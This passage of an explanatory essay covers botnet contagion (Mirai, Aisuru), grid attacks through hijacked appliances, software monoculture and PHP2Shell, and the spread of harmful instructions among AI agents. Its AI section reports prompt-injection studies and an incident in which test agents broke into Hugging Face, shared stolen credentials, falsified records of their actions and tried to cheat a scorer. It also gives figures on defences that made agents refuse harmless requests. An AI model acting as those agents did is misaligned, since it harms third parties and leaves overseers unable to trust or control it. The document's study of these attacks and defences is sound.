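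$$R_0 = 1+\frac{D\ln 2}{T}.$$

With Mirai's early doubling time of 1.25 hours, this gives:

| Average time before cleaning | $R_0$ | Share of weak devices to secure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2.1 | 53% |
| 6 hours | 4.3 | 77% |
| 1 day | 14 | 93% |
| 1 week | 94 | 99% |

Few people restart a security camera every day, so only the last two rows are realistic. Cleaning devices faster is an alternative to securing more of them, but hardly anyone can do it.

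Even when $R$ is below 1, an outbreak can infect many devices. At $R = 0.95$, each original infection leads to about 19 others before the outbreak dies out, and an attacker can keep starting new outbreaks. A low $R$ also does not limit an attacker who infects each device directly instead of relying on devices to infect one another.

### Hijacked appliances and the power grid

Mirai's cameras could only send data, but the botnet gave three Princeton engineers the idea of one made of high-wattage appliances, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Electrical Engineering*. Wi-Fi-connected heaters and air conditioners may draw 1,500 to 5,000 watts each, Dark Reading's *Electrical Grid Attack via IoT Devices Successfully Simulated* reports. A botnet of 600,000 of them, Mirai's size at its peak, could switch on 0.9 to 3 gigawatts at once, about the output of one to three large power-station units.

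A power grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. When demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. If it drops too far, some generators disconnect to avoid damage, which reduces supply further. The extra current can also overload a transmission line. Once that line shuts down, its load moves to other lines, which may also overload. The attacker doesn't have to break into the grid's control systems, which are much better protected than a water heater.

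Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated such attacks in *BlackIoT* and found that they could cause local power cuts and, in the worst cases, large blackouts. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak, a 1% rise in demand, which about 200,000 air conditioners could produce, started a cascade that cut off most of the load.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) objected in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that this work had left out much of the grid's protective equipment. Engineers build grids to survive the sudden loss of a large power station, which upsets the balance between supply and demand in much the same way as a surge in demand. If the frequency falls too far, automatic switches cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. When they modelled these protections on a large North American grid, the attacks could split the network and force some of these cuts, but most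 did not cause a general blackout.

The reply is more convincing about the danger of a total blackout than about the harm to individual households. Cutting off a neighbourhood to save the grid still leaves people there without electricity, even though they may not own any hacked appliances. The two studies also used different grids, so a weaker network than the North American one might do worse. No such attack is known to have happened. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* that the two types are routers and cameras, so criminals seem satisfied with devices that send data.

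These protections are limits built into the environment, so they work no matter who owns the appliances or how badly the makers secured them. The five-second pause in E-mini trading did a similar job in 2010, but it stopped everyone's trading, whereas the grid's switches cut off some customers to protect the rest.

### The largest botnets of 2025 and 2026

The record for attack traffic is now about fifty times the peak of the attack on Krebs. In the third quarter of 2025, Cloudflare recorded a peak of 29.7 terabits per second from Aisuru, a botnet of an estimated 1 to 4 million devices. In the following quarter, Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf, reached 31.4 terabits per second. Cloudflare called this the largest attack ever publicly disclosed, according to PC Gamer's *An unprecedented bombardment* (2026). Cloudflare reported no larger attack for the first nine months of 2026.

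Mirai's successors have more devices, and each device sends more traffic. At Aisuru's peak, each device would have sent 7 to 30 megabits per second if all of them took part. Faster home internet connections have presumably helped the attackers.

Counts of attacks vary even more than counts of devices. ThaiCERT's *New “Kimwolf” Botnet Enslaves Over 1.8 Million Android TVs* (2025) reports a finding by the Chinese security laboratory XLab that Kimwolf issued 1.7 billion attack commands in three days. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) gives a figure of more than 25,000, without limiting the count to a period. Repetition may explain part of the gap, because control servers often send the same order many times. Mirai's 64,000 recorded commands fell to 15,200 attacks after researchers removed duplicates.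 Companies that measure attacks also disagree. For the first half of 2026, the security firm NetScout counted 9.1 million attacks worldwide, according to Gibson's *Massive surge in high-capacity DDoS attacks* (2026), while Cloudflare counted 23.2 million on its own network, excluding floods of web requests.

On 19 March 2026, American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police took action against the people suspected of running them. Together the four botnets had infected more than three million devices. Kimwolf and JackSkid had reached devices behind firewalls, where Mirai's direct search would usually have failed.

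Attack counts since then don't clearly show that the operation worked. Cloudflare blocked 130 attacks of over 1 terabit per second in the first quarter of 2026, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare (2026) suggests that the latest fall may reflect the police action, but the sixfold rise came directly after that action. Seizing a control server stops one group from giving orders but doesn't repair the devices, and new botnets named Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot have already appeared. In August alone, almost ten years after Mirai's code became public, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classified as Mirai's, about a fifth of all the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter. Pogorelec reports that attackers are also still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys products.

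Most attacks are much smaller and very short. In the third quarter, 98% of the attacks Cloudflare blocked stayed below 1 gigabit per second and 96% ended within ten minutes, before most companies could get an engineer to look at them. So defences have to be automatic. A small website can't build its own, and many sites now rely on Cloudflare, as Dyn's customers relied on Dyn.

Some of the largest botnets are made up of devices that were infected before anybody bought them. These botnets don't spread from device to device, but they grow with every device sold, even if their reproduction number is zero. BadBox 2.0 had more than 10 million devices, mostly running a free version of Android without Google's protections, according to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). In late October 2026, Google led a takedown of XCPE, which had 1.3 million devices, mostly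 TV boxes. Criminals used BadBox 2.0 for advertising fraud and other crimes. They used XCPE mainly to route traffic through the owners' home connections, so that it seemed to come from ordinary households, and also to fake ad views. Unlike a flood of traffic, such uses are unlikely to attract attention.

### Who pays for a weak device

On the day of the attack on Krebs, 41.5% of Mirai's devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. Over the following months, half of its victims were in the United States. Owners had little reason to notice the infection, since their devices kept working and searched for others to infect so slowly that they hardly used the connection.

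Some victims of the four botnets reported losses of tens of thousands of dollars, according to the U.S. Justice Department. Suppose that an attack by 100,000 cameras costs its victim $50,000, or 50 cents per camera, and that securing a camera adds $2 to its price. Four such attacks would cost victims as much as securing every camera, but the owners would have saved nothing by paying for security. An owner who secured one camera anyway would achieve almost nothing alone, because the victim wouldn't notice the difference between an attack by 100,000 cameras and one by 99,999. In Varian's terms, the owner's $v$ is close to zero. *Understanding Internet of Things Malware by Analyzing Endpoints in their Static Artifacts* cites a 2018 finding that fewer than half of consumers change their devices' default passwords.

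Makers also have little reason to act. Shoppers can compare prices and picture quality but can't see how secure a camera is, so a company that spends the extra $2 may lose sales to one that doesn't. Antonakakis and colleagues found that even some of the world's leading electronics makers had failed to take adequate precautions. A different random password for each device would have defeated the original Mirai, and some countries now ban shared factory passwords.

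Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concludes that Videostrong, the Chinese company that made the XCPE boxes, built and ran the botnet itself for money. Krebs, whose website Mirai had attacked ten years earlier, quotes Google in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) as saying that Videostrong had sold access to criminals. The company was therefore not just indifferent to security but had a financial interest in keeping its own products insecure. The hidden program is still on the boxes and their owners can't remove it, according to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026). Google has barred Videostrong from making certified Android devices, which it could do only because it controls access to that market.

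Internet providers may be better placed to act than owners or makers. In September 2016, 100 networks contained 79% of the devices infected with Mirai, and a hundred providers are much easier to reach than several hundred thousand households. By February 2017, the number of infected devices on Telefónica's Colombian network had fallen by 38,589, or 98.5%, which suggests that the company had acted. However, providers too lose little when their customers' cameras are used to attack someone on another continent.

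## Harmful instructions and behaviour that spread between AI agents

Mirai got into cameras by guessing their passwords. A language-model agent is exposed much more broadly, because anything it reads can change what it does. Its owner's instructions, web pages, emails and messages from other agents all reach the model as text, and no fixed boundary inside the model separates the text it should obey from the text it should only read. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker leaves instructions where an agent will read them. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but the training doesn't always work.

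If the agent then writes something that makes other agents obey the same instructions, the compromise spreads. This contagion resembles Mirai's, except that agents spread text, which they often reword. Agents can also pick up bad ideas from one another without an attack. Researchers have staged many deliberate attacks in simulations, but the best-documented real case, at OpenAI in July 2026, had no attacker.

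### Early demonstrations

In *Agent Smith* (2024), Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that could read pictures and text and chatted in random pairs. The researchers put one doctored picture into the memory of a single agent. The picture made that agent behave harmfully and show the picture to its partners, which then did the same. If the number of compromised agents doubles every round, one becomes a million after 20 rounds. All the agents ran on the same model, and the researchers had designed the picture to fool that model, so the contagion depended on a common flaw.

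Lee and Tiwari got a similar effect with text alone in *Prompt Infection* (2024). Their instructions copied themselves from agent to agent, even when the agents did not share all their messages. Labelling each message as written by a user or by another agent reduced the spread considerably when combined with other safeguards. In the same year, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi showed that instructions could also copy themselves among AI email assistants.

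These experiments show that contagion between agents is possible, but not how likely it is in ordinary use, because the researchers designed both the attack and the environment in which it spread.

### One compromised agent in a team of seven

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a more realistic workplace, a chemistry laboratory run entirely by seven agents. One managed the project, one operated the robot, and the others did tasks such as reviewing the literature or analysing data. Once the team had started work, the researchers sent one agent an instruction that would make the robot cause an explosion if the team followed it. They never sent it to the manager, whose authority would have helped the attack, or to the robot's operator, which would probably have obeyed at once without telling anyone. The instruction therefore usually had to spread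 to other agents before it could do harm.

The researchers tried four defences. Two were warnings in the agents' standing instructions. The passive warning told agents to be wary of suspicious messages, and the active one also told them to alert the other agents. The other two, which the researchers called vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request. In the passive version the agent had only refused the request, and in the active version it had also warned the other agents.

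The researchers tested each defence, and a team with no defence, in 36 runs with each of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. In a separate test, they sent single agents unusual but harmless requests to find out whether the defences made the agents less willing to cooperate.

| Defence | Runs that ended in an explosion, out of 180 | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 87% |
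| Passive warning | 23 | 52% |
| Active warning | 22 | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 30 | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 18 | 88% |

The warnings roughly halved the number of explosions, but they also made the agents refuse many harmless requests. The effect was most extreme in the newest model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With either warning it had no explosions in 36 runs, compared with 7 without a defence, but its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with the passive warning and 17% with the active one. The team was safer partly because its agents cooperated less with one another.

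The vaccine results suggest that this trade-off is avoidable. With the passive vaccine, the same model had no explosions and still accepted 92% of harmless requests. But that vaccine didn't help GPT-4o mini, which blew up the laboratory in half its runs with or without it. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, did worse with warnings, going from 5 explosions to 10 with the passive warning and 12 with the active one. This may be partly chance, since 36 runs per condition is a small sample. Even a result of no explosions in 36 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%.

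Peigné and colleagues used simple attacks and models that are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to today's agents. Two other observations should stay relevant for longer. First, the agents mostly passed the instruction on in their own words, so a filter that looked for the original text would have missed most later versions. A reworded instruction may also lack a fixed mark like the one that let researchers recognise Mirai's probes. Second, one robot performed the procedures behind all 135 explosions in the 900 runs. Making that robot unable to carry out dangerous procedures would have prevented every explosion, whatever the agents believed.

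### Where the attacker sits in the network

An attacker that can persuade other agents by argument doesn't need hidden instructions. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied groups of agents that discuss a question over several rounds while one member argues for a wrong answer and never changes its position. They described these discussions with an equation sociologists had developed for human groups, and they report that it closely matches how agents built on several families of language models change their answers. Groups usually settle in fewer than ten rounds.

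In a simplified form of the equation, each honest agent $i$ ends up with the opinion

$$b_i = (1-\psi)\,s_i + \psi\,\bar b_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is the view it started with, $\bar b_i$ is the average opinion of the agents it listens to, weighted by how much it trusts them, and $\psi$ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far it gives in to them. An agent with $\psi = 0$ ignores everyone, and one with $\psi = 1$ has no view of its own to return to.

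Suppose that the group is arranged like a star, with one agent at the hub through which all the others communicate. If the attacker is at the hub, the others hear nobody else, so $\bar b_i$ is simply the attacker's opinion. The attacker then contributes all of its own opinion and a share $\psi$ of everybody else's. In a group of $N$ agents, its share of the average final opinion is

$$r_{\text{hub}} = \frac{1+(N-1)\,\psi}{N}.$$

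An attacker at the edge of the star has to persuade an honest hub first, and the hub listens to all the other agents too. If every agent can talk to every other, the attacker reaches everybody directly but competes with everybody for attention. For $\psi = 0.5$ and agents that trust all their contacts equally, the formulas that Abedini and colleagues derive for the three arrangements give these shares:

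| Agents in the group | Attacker at the hub | Everyone connected | Attacker at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 58% | 31% | 23% |
| 21 | 52% | 9% | 6% |
| 101 | 50% | 2% | 1% |

In a group of six, an attacker at the hub has about twice the influence it would have elsewhere. In a group of 101, it has about 25 times as much as in a fully connected group, because adding honest agents dilutes an attacker's influence everywhere except at the hub. A very persuasive attacker can offset some of this dilution. If each of the other 100 agents in the fully connected group gives the attacker half of its attention, the attacker's share of influence rises from 2% to 34%.

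Making agents more stubborn lowers $\psi$ and protects them from every kind of attacker, but a group of stubborn agents finds it hard to agree on anything. The warnings in the chemistry laboratory had much the same drawback. Abedini and colleagues therefore prefer agents that adjust their trust over time and gradually stop listening to a member that behaves suspiciously. In their experiments, this limited the attacker's influence while the group went on cooperating, even when the attacker adapted to the defence.

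The attacker in this model can only talk to other agents. It can't rewrite their instructions or change who is connected to whom. If somebody removes the attacker, the other agents drift back towards their original views if they had some attachment to them. When they have no such attachment ($\psi = 1$), they don't drift back, and a single stubborn attacker eventually persuades every agent from any position in the network, although this takes longer from the edge.

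### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test measured how well models could exploit software weaknesses, using 898 tasks from a collection called ExploitGym. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access.

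The agents did, however, share an internal store of software packages, and they could write to it. In May, during a training run, an agent left a note there asking for a missing file it needed to finish its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month they were using this improvised message board to help one another reach the internet. In early July, heavy use by the agents crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day an agent started a new board.

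OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records for six days. Two work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count roughly 1,200 agents on the new board and more than 70,000 messages and files. On 10 July one agent posted working login credentials for Hugging Face that it had found on the public internet. Early the next morning the same agent discovered how to get private data out of the company's servers, and another agent repeated this and posted the result. The share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and about 700 took part in all.

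OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until a week later.

The attack was also pointless, because OpenAI's automated scorer didn't check how the agents got their answers. Most of the agents involved already had the right answers to their tasks, which they had got by cheating. They expected the scorer to check their methods, and hoped that attacking Hugging Face would show them how to deceive it.

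### What the agents picked up from one another

Agents also picked up techniques from each other. On 9 July an agent posted a way to falsify parts of the record of its own actions. At least 30 agents had managed to do this by the end of that day, and at least 96 had by 13 July, although a few had discovered the method by themselves. Human intruders can also share new methods with colleagues, but few groups would have 30 members using one by the same evening.

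The agents also adopted one another's goals. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant one treated this as permission, although the other agent had no more authority than it did. An agent argued for continuing the attack because of "peers doing it", according to reasoning that OpenAI showed at a security conference in August. Others risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group, sometimes under pressure from agents assigned to recruit volunteers.

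OpenAI traces this behaviour to training in which models learn to divide work among several agents. An agent that has learned to accept assignments from a coordinator may not distinguish well between one its developer appointed and one that appointed itself. The largest coordinator on the board sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it, either directly or through other agents.

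Some agents read the board, judged that the others were doing something wrong and left. One asked for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and another refused because this would manipulate a real person. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts seldom changed what an agent did. They found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

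Wijk and colleagues also used an AI system to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Agents could have more than one motive. The system found that 97 wanted information about the scorer, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 were following an assignment, and 21 wanted to help their peers. If the classification is roughly right, most agents joined because the board offered a way to get something they already wanted, and fewer joined out of loyalty to the group. The researchers did not check the classification in detail. They had to leave much of their analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too kindly.

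### How much of the incident was contagion

The 1,200 agents on the board were a small, non-random sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. The 898 tasks included 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with unsolved tasks searched widely for some way to cheat, and the search led them to the messages.

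Anderson therefore suspects that the agents were unusually easy to influence, because the board gave them a justification for something they were already doing. The incident can't show how a well-behaved agent with a solvable task would have responded to the same messages.

The agents also had a lot in common before they communicated. About 95% of those in the attack ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. Part of its training took place while the earlier message board existed. The agent that started the main board on 8 July did not know that others had set up a different one a few hours before, and two agents separately came up with the idea of a personal mailbox. This looks more like a shared flaw than contagion, and it explains why erasing the first board achieved so little. The agents mainly copied the means of attack,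 such as stolen credentials and working exploits, which only one agent had to find.

When agents share discoveries in this way, the group becomes as dangerous as its most successful member. Suppose that each of 700 agents has a 0.5% chance of finding a way into a company's systems, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 97%, and once that agent posts its method, all 700 can use it. This is Varian's best-shot case with the agents as attackers, and for the company it is as bad as the weakest-link case.

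OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its customers' models have. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests about hacking, to learn what the models could do without them. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. According to OpenAI, the monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of trouble "did not run" on these evaluations. Anderson makes the stronger claim that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking requests.

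These omissions probably mattered a lot. When OpenAI later added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100. A reduction from 700 would-be attackers to seven would have lowered the 97% in the example above to about 3%. OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

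OpenAI had earlier warnings, but monitoring would have helped only if somebody had acted on them. In late May, a team inside the company saw an agent using the message board. On 27 June, staff traced an alert about suspicious network activity to agents that were using the package store as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The board kept its influence even after many of the agents that wrote on it had gone. A large group of agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think that an outside process shut them down. Activity may also have fallen because the agents had found nothing useful at Hugging Face. But a week later, agents built on a different internal model found security keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package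 store, and used them to regain control of the store without needing a direct message from the earlier group.

Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also caught instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinating through public code repositories across separate test runs and using accounts that other agents had created. This incident seems to have been milder than the one involving OpenAI's models. The same doubt applies, since these agents may also have been looking for a way to cheat before they found one another.

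### Hijacked models in 2026

The OpenAI agents had no human attacker behind them. Criminals hijacked language models in 2026, but the known cases look more like theft of computing power than contagion. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes a decoy server that the security company Symantec had disguised as an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, the decoy captured the complete instructions of an agent designed to carry out cyberattacks, taking up to 100,000 actions without human approval.

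That agent searches the internet for language models that their owners have left open to anyone, and does its reasoning on them. The owner pays for the computing, and the attacker stays anonymous and has no account that a model's provider could close. The instructions came with about 74 tools for tasks such as finding targets, stealing passwords and managing botnets. Symantec saw no completed attack, because its decoy did not run the tools.

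Other security companies observed similar activity earlier in the year. According to Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent*, somebody connected to an exposed model on 19 March and sent it 150 hacking tools to operate. On 12 June, Sysdig saw an attacker use exposed models to direct an automated hacking program. Sysdig also cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own computer. An attacker could try any of these servers, but the count does not measure how many have been hijacked. All these companies sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to publicise the danger, though their observations are quite specific.

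None of these reports describes a hijacked model hijacking another. The attacker's own program has to find each model, so the number of hijacked models grows only as fast as that program can search. Closing an exposed server removes it from the attacker's reach without any need to clean up the others.

A July 2026 study pointed to a threat closer to a new Mirai botnet. *Top AI tools such as OpenClaw and Github Copilot can be hijacked* (Cawley, 2026) reports that researchers found nine of the most popular AI platforms vulnerable to an attack that could assemble a botnet. The attack exploits *hallucinations*, the false details that language models sometimes make up. If many agents make up the same detail, an attacker could use it to exploit them all, without any agent having to infect another. The researchers demonstrated a weakness, but no botnet of this kind is known to exist.

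| Case | What someone observed | What remains a possibility |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | Hundreds of agents sharing exploits and breaking into another company | The same behaviour under the safeguards that customers' agents have |
| Exposed models, March and June 2026 | Attackers connecting hacking tools to other people's models | Spread from one hijacked model to the next |
| Symantec's decoy, summer 2026 | Full instructions for an agent that uses exposed models | A completed attack by that agent |
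| Nine AI platforms, July 2026 | A weakness that researchers found in all nine | A working botnet of hijacked agents |

### Whether harmful ideas are easy to stop

The most reassuring evidence comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which studied ideas that propagate themselves among language-model agents. Anderson summarises its findings as showing that the risk is currently easy to mitigate. He adds that this may be partly because realistic spread is hard to simulate, since ideas that researchers invent for an experiment may be less contagious than ideas that arise among agents with a problem to solve. The most popular idea among the OpenAI agents, that a scorer was reading their records, was false and unremarkable, but it appealed to agents that were trying hard to pass.

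Anderson contrasts this with work by Weckbecker and colleagues (2026) on a related danger, messages that influence the next agent through subliminal associations. An ordinary harmful message contains an explicit instruction that a filter or a human reader can look for, but one that works by association may look entirely innocent, which would make it much harder to catch. As with Mirai, a filter could end an outbreak without catching every message, but it would have to catch enough to bring the reproduction number below 1.

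The two findings are compatible, because visible instructions may be easy to filter while hidden associations are not. Researchers would have to test both in the same network to learn which matters more in practice, using a filter whose designers had never seen the messages. They would also have to follow both through several generations of agents, because an effect that fades by the third agent is a much smaller problem than one that keeps its strength. It would also help to have an unrelated model reword every message before passing it on. Visible instructions would often survive this, as they did in the chemistry laboratory. If hidden associations did not, rewording would be a simple defence against the form that is hardest to detect.

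Resolving the doubt about the Hugging Face incident would take a different experiment. Researchers could randomly assign agents solvable or unsolvable tasks, then show some of them the real message board and others a version without the calls to attack. If only the agents with unsolvable tasks joined the attack, the remedy would be to let agents give up. If the others joined too, the messages themselves would be the danger. OpenAI still has the messages. It has locked away the model that did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is in public use.

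## Whether a more varied population of agents is safer

Security engineers call a population a *monoculture* when its members run the same model or software, or depend on the same supplier, so that one flaw can affect all of them. About 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on one model, and Mirai grew so large partly because makers gave every camera of a given model the same password. Variety among agents, or *heterogeneity*, helps only if it makes them fail in different ways. Even then it can raise the risk, because an environment with many kinds of agent is more likely to contain a bad one.

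### The dispute over Windows

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) called the dominance of Windows, which then ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, a danger to society. They argued that spare machines protect a hospital against random breakdowns because two machines seldom break down in the same hour. But spares are little use against a worm, since they have the same flaw as the machines they replace. Only computers of a different kind can stop the worm from spreading. They therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

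A trade association that had warned about Microsoft during the American antitrust case published the report, though it said the seven authors had reached their conclusions independently. Dan Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake afterwards, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

The reproduction number $R$, which determines whether a worm such as Mirai keeps spreading, also shows what a cap could achieve. Suppose that an infected computer passes a worm to $R_0$ others when all of them share the flaw. If $n$ designs have equal shares and only one has the flaw, most attempts reach the wrong design, and

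$$R = \frac{R_0}{n}.$$

If each design's share is capped at 50%, a worm with $R_0 = 4$ can still have $R = 2$ and spread through the flawed half. With five equally common designs, $R$ is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. To stop contagion, each design's share has to be below $1/R_0$. If Mirai's devices stayed infected for a day on average, the cap would have to be about 7%.

Attackers can also get around a cap by using several flaws at once. Geer and colleagues themselves pointed out that the Nimda worm could spread through any of five flaws. A worm that can exploit two designs can spread through a mix of them as easily as through either alone.

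In *Software Monoculture* (December 2010), Schneier, one of the seven authors, still thought monocultures dangerous but found three weaknesses in the argument. First, computers that run the same software are much less alike than potatoes of one variety, because they have different settings, updates and firewalls. The Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety is expensive, and Schneier thought one system run by experts far safer than two run by people who know each less well. Third, two or three varieties are too few to help much, and they can do harm, since a network is roughly as secure as its least secure part.

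Readers who commented on the essay objected that Schneier was thinking of one company's network. Just as a farmer can grow a single variety of potato as long as the neighbours grow others, each company could run one system while the industry as a whole ran several. That answers much of the complaint about cost, but not the one about the weakest part, because in a shared environment the least secure design may belong to another company.

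### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP, a programming language used on web servers, is an even larger monoculture than some of those Schneier had in mind. About 70% of websites use it, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, in one of them, a request that used up its allotted memory at the wrong moment could make PHP keep unfinished data and use it later.

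The servers at risk were ordinary computers rather than AI agents, but AI helped people attack them. Researchers had found several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, and the maintainers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the problem. In 2026 the security company Calif built working attacks with some help from AI. So a design can become more likely to have a serious flaw long after its code last changed.

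Many owners didn't know whether they belonged to this monoculture. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP and where to get the fix. Kovacs's *Tech and Security Companies Respond to PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Red Hat among the companies that published advisories. A customer who had carefully bought from different suppliers might still have had the same component in several products.

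The first known attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire's (2026) *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in the 45 minutes after the announcement and millions by the next day. But on 22 October, Constantin's (2026) *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any attempt succeed. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

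It's still not clear how much damage followed. On 4 November, Ferreira wrote that the exploit "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

According to Whittaker, the expected wave of break-ins did not come in October because PHP's developers had quietly given the fixes to the largest hosting companies before announcing the flaws, and because the flaws were hard to exploit. The early patching worked partly because PHP is a monoculture, so one set of fixes and a few large hosts can protect much of the web. Attackers could exploit the flaws only under certain conditions, which supports Schneier's point that computers with the same software are not equally exposed.

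The precautions also did some harm. Kelly (2026) reported in *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* that security agencies told operators to install the fixes at once or take their systems offline. Japanese banks and airlines suspended services, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Like the robotaxi's safe stop, going offline is a precaution that causes harm when many systems do it at once.

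The October fixes did not end the danger. Many servers run outdated versions of PHP, and another serious flaw was disclosed two days after the release. PHP's developers were still preparing a fix for it on 19 November, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*.

### Ten designs instead of one

If the web had relied on ten languages with 7% each, a flaw like PHP2Shell would have exposed far fewer sites, but there would have been ten languages in which to find one. To see when that exchange is worth making, suppose that each design of agent has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and that a flaw makes every agent of that design fail. With a single design, the chance that everything fails is 5%. With $n$ independent designs, each of which has a chance $p$ of being flawed, the chance that at least $m$ of them are flawed is

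$$P(\text{at least } m) = \sum_{j=m}^{n}\binom{n}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}.$$

For designs with equal shares of the population and $p = 0.05$, this gives:

| Share of agents that must fail for wide harm | One design | Two designs | Ten designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9.8% | 40% |
| 20% | 5% | 9.8% | 8.6% |
| 30% | 5% | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.8% | 0.006% |
| 60% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.0003% |

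The average share of failed agents is 5% in every column. If one flawed design is enough to cause widespread harm, going from one design to ten raises the risk eightfold. If it takes three flawed designs out of the ten, the same change cuts the risk by more than three quarters. Ten designs are therefore the wrong choice for a tightly spaced platoon, where one hostile vehicle can cause a crash, but a good choice for a city that can cope with a fair number of stopped cars.

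A little variety can be worse than none. In intermediate traffic, roughly 30% of cars would have to stop before Manhattan's streets became disconnected. At that threshold, the risk is 5% with one design, 9.8% with two and 14% with three, because each design is still common enough to do the damage alone. With four designs, the risk drops to 1.4% because no single design reaches the threshold. Schneier considered two varieties little better than one, but in this example they are worse. The 50% cap of Geer and colleagues has the same problem wherever losing half of the computers would be a disaster.

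Market shares are seldom equal in practice. If one design has 40% of the market and six others have 10% each, the largest can cross the 30% threshold by itself, so the risk is at least 5% however varied the rest are. A regulator who wanted to use variety to improve safety would have to watch the largest share and could mostly ignore the number of suppliers.

### Whether different designs fail separately

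The figures for ten designs depend on the often false assumption that a flaw in one design makes a flaw in another no more likely. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported the classic test of this assumption. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defence problem, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases.

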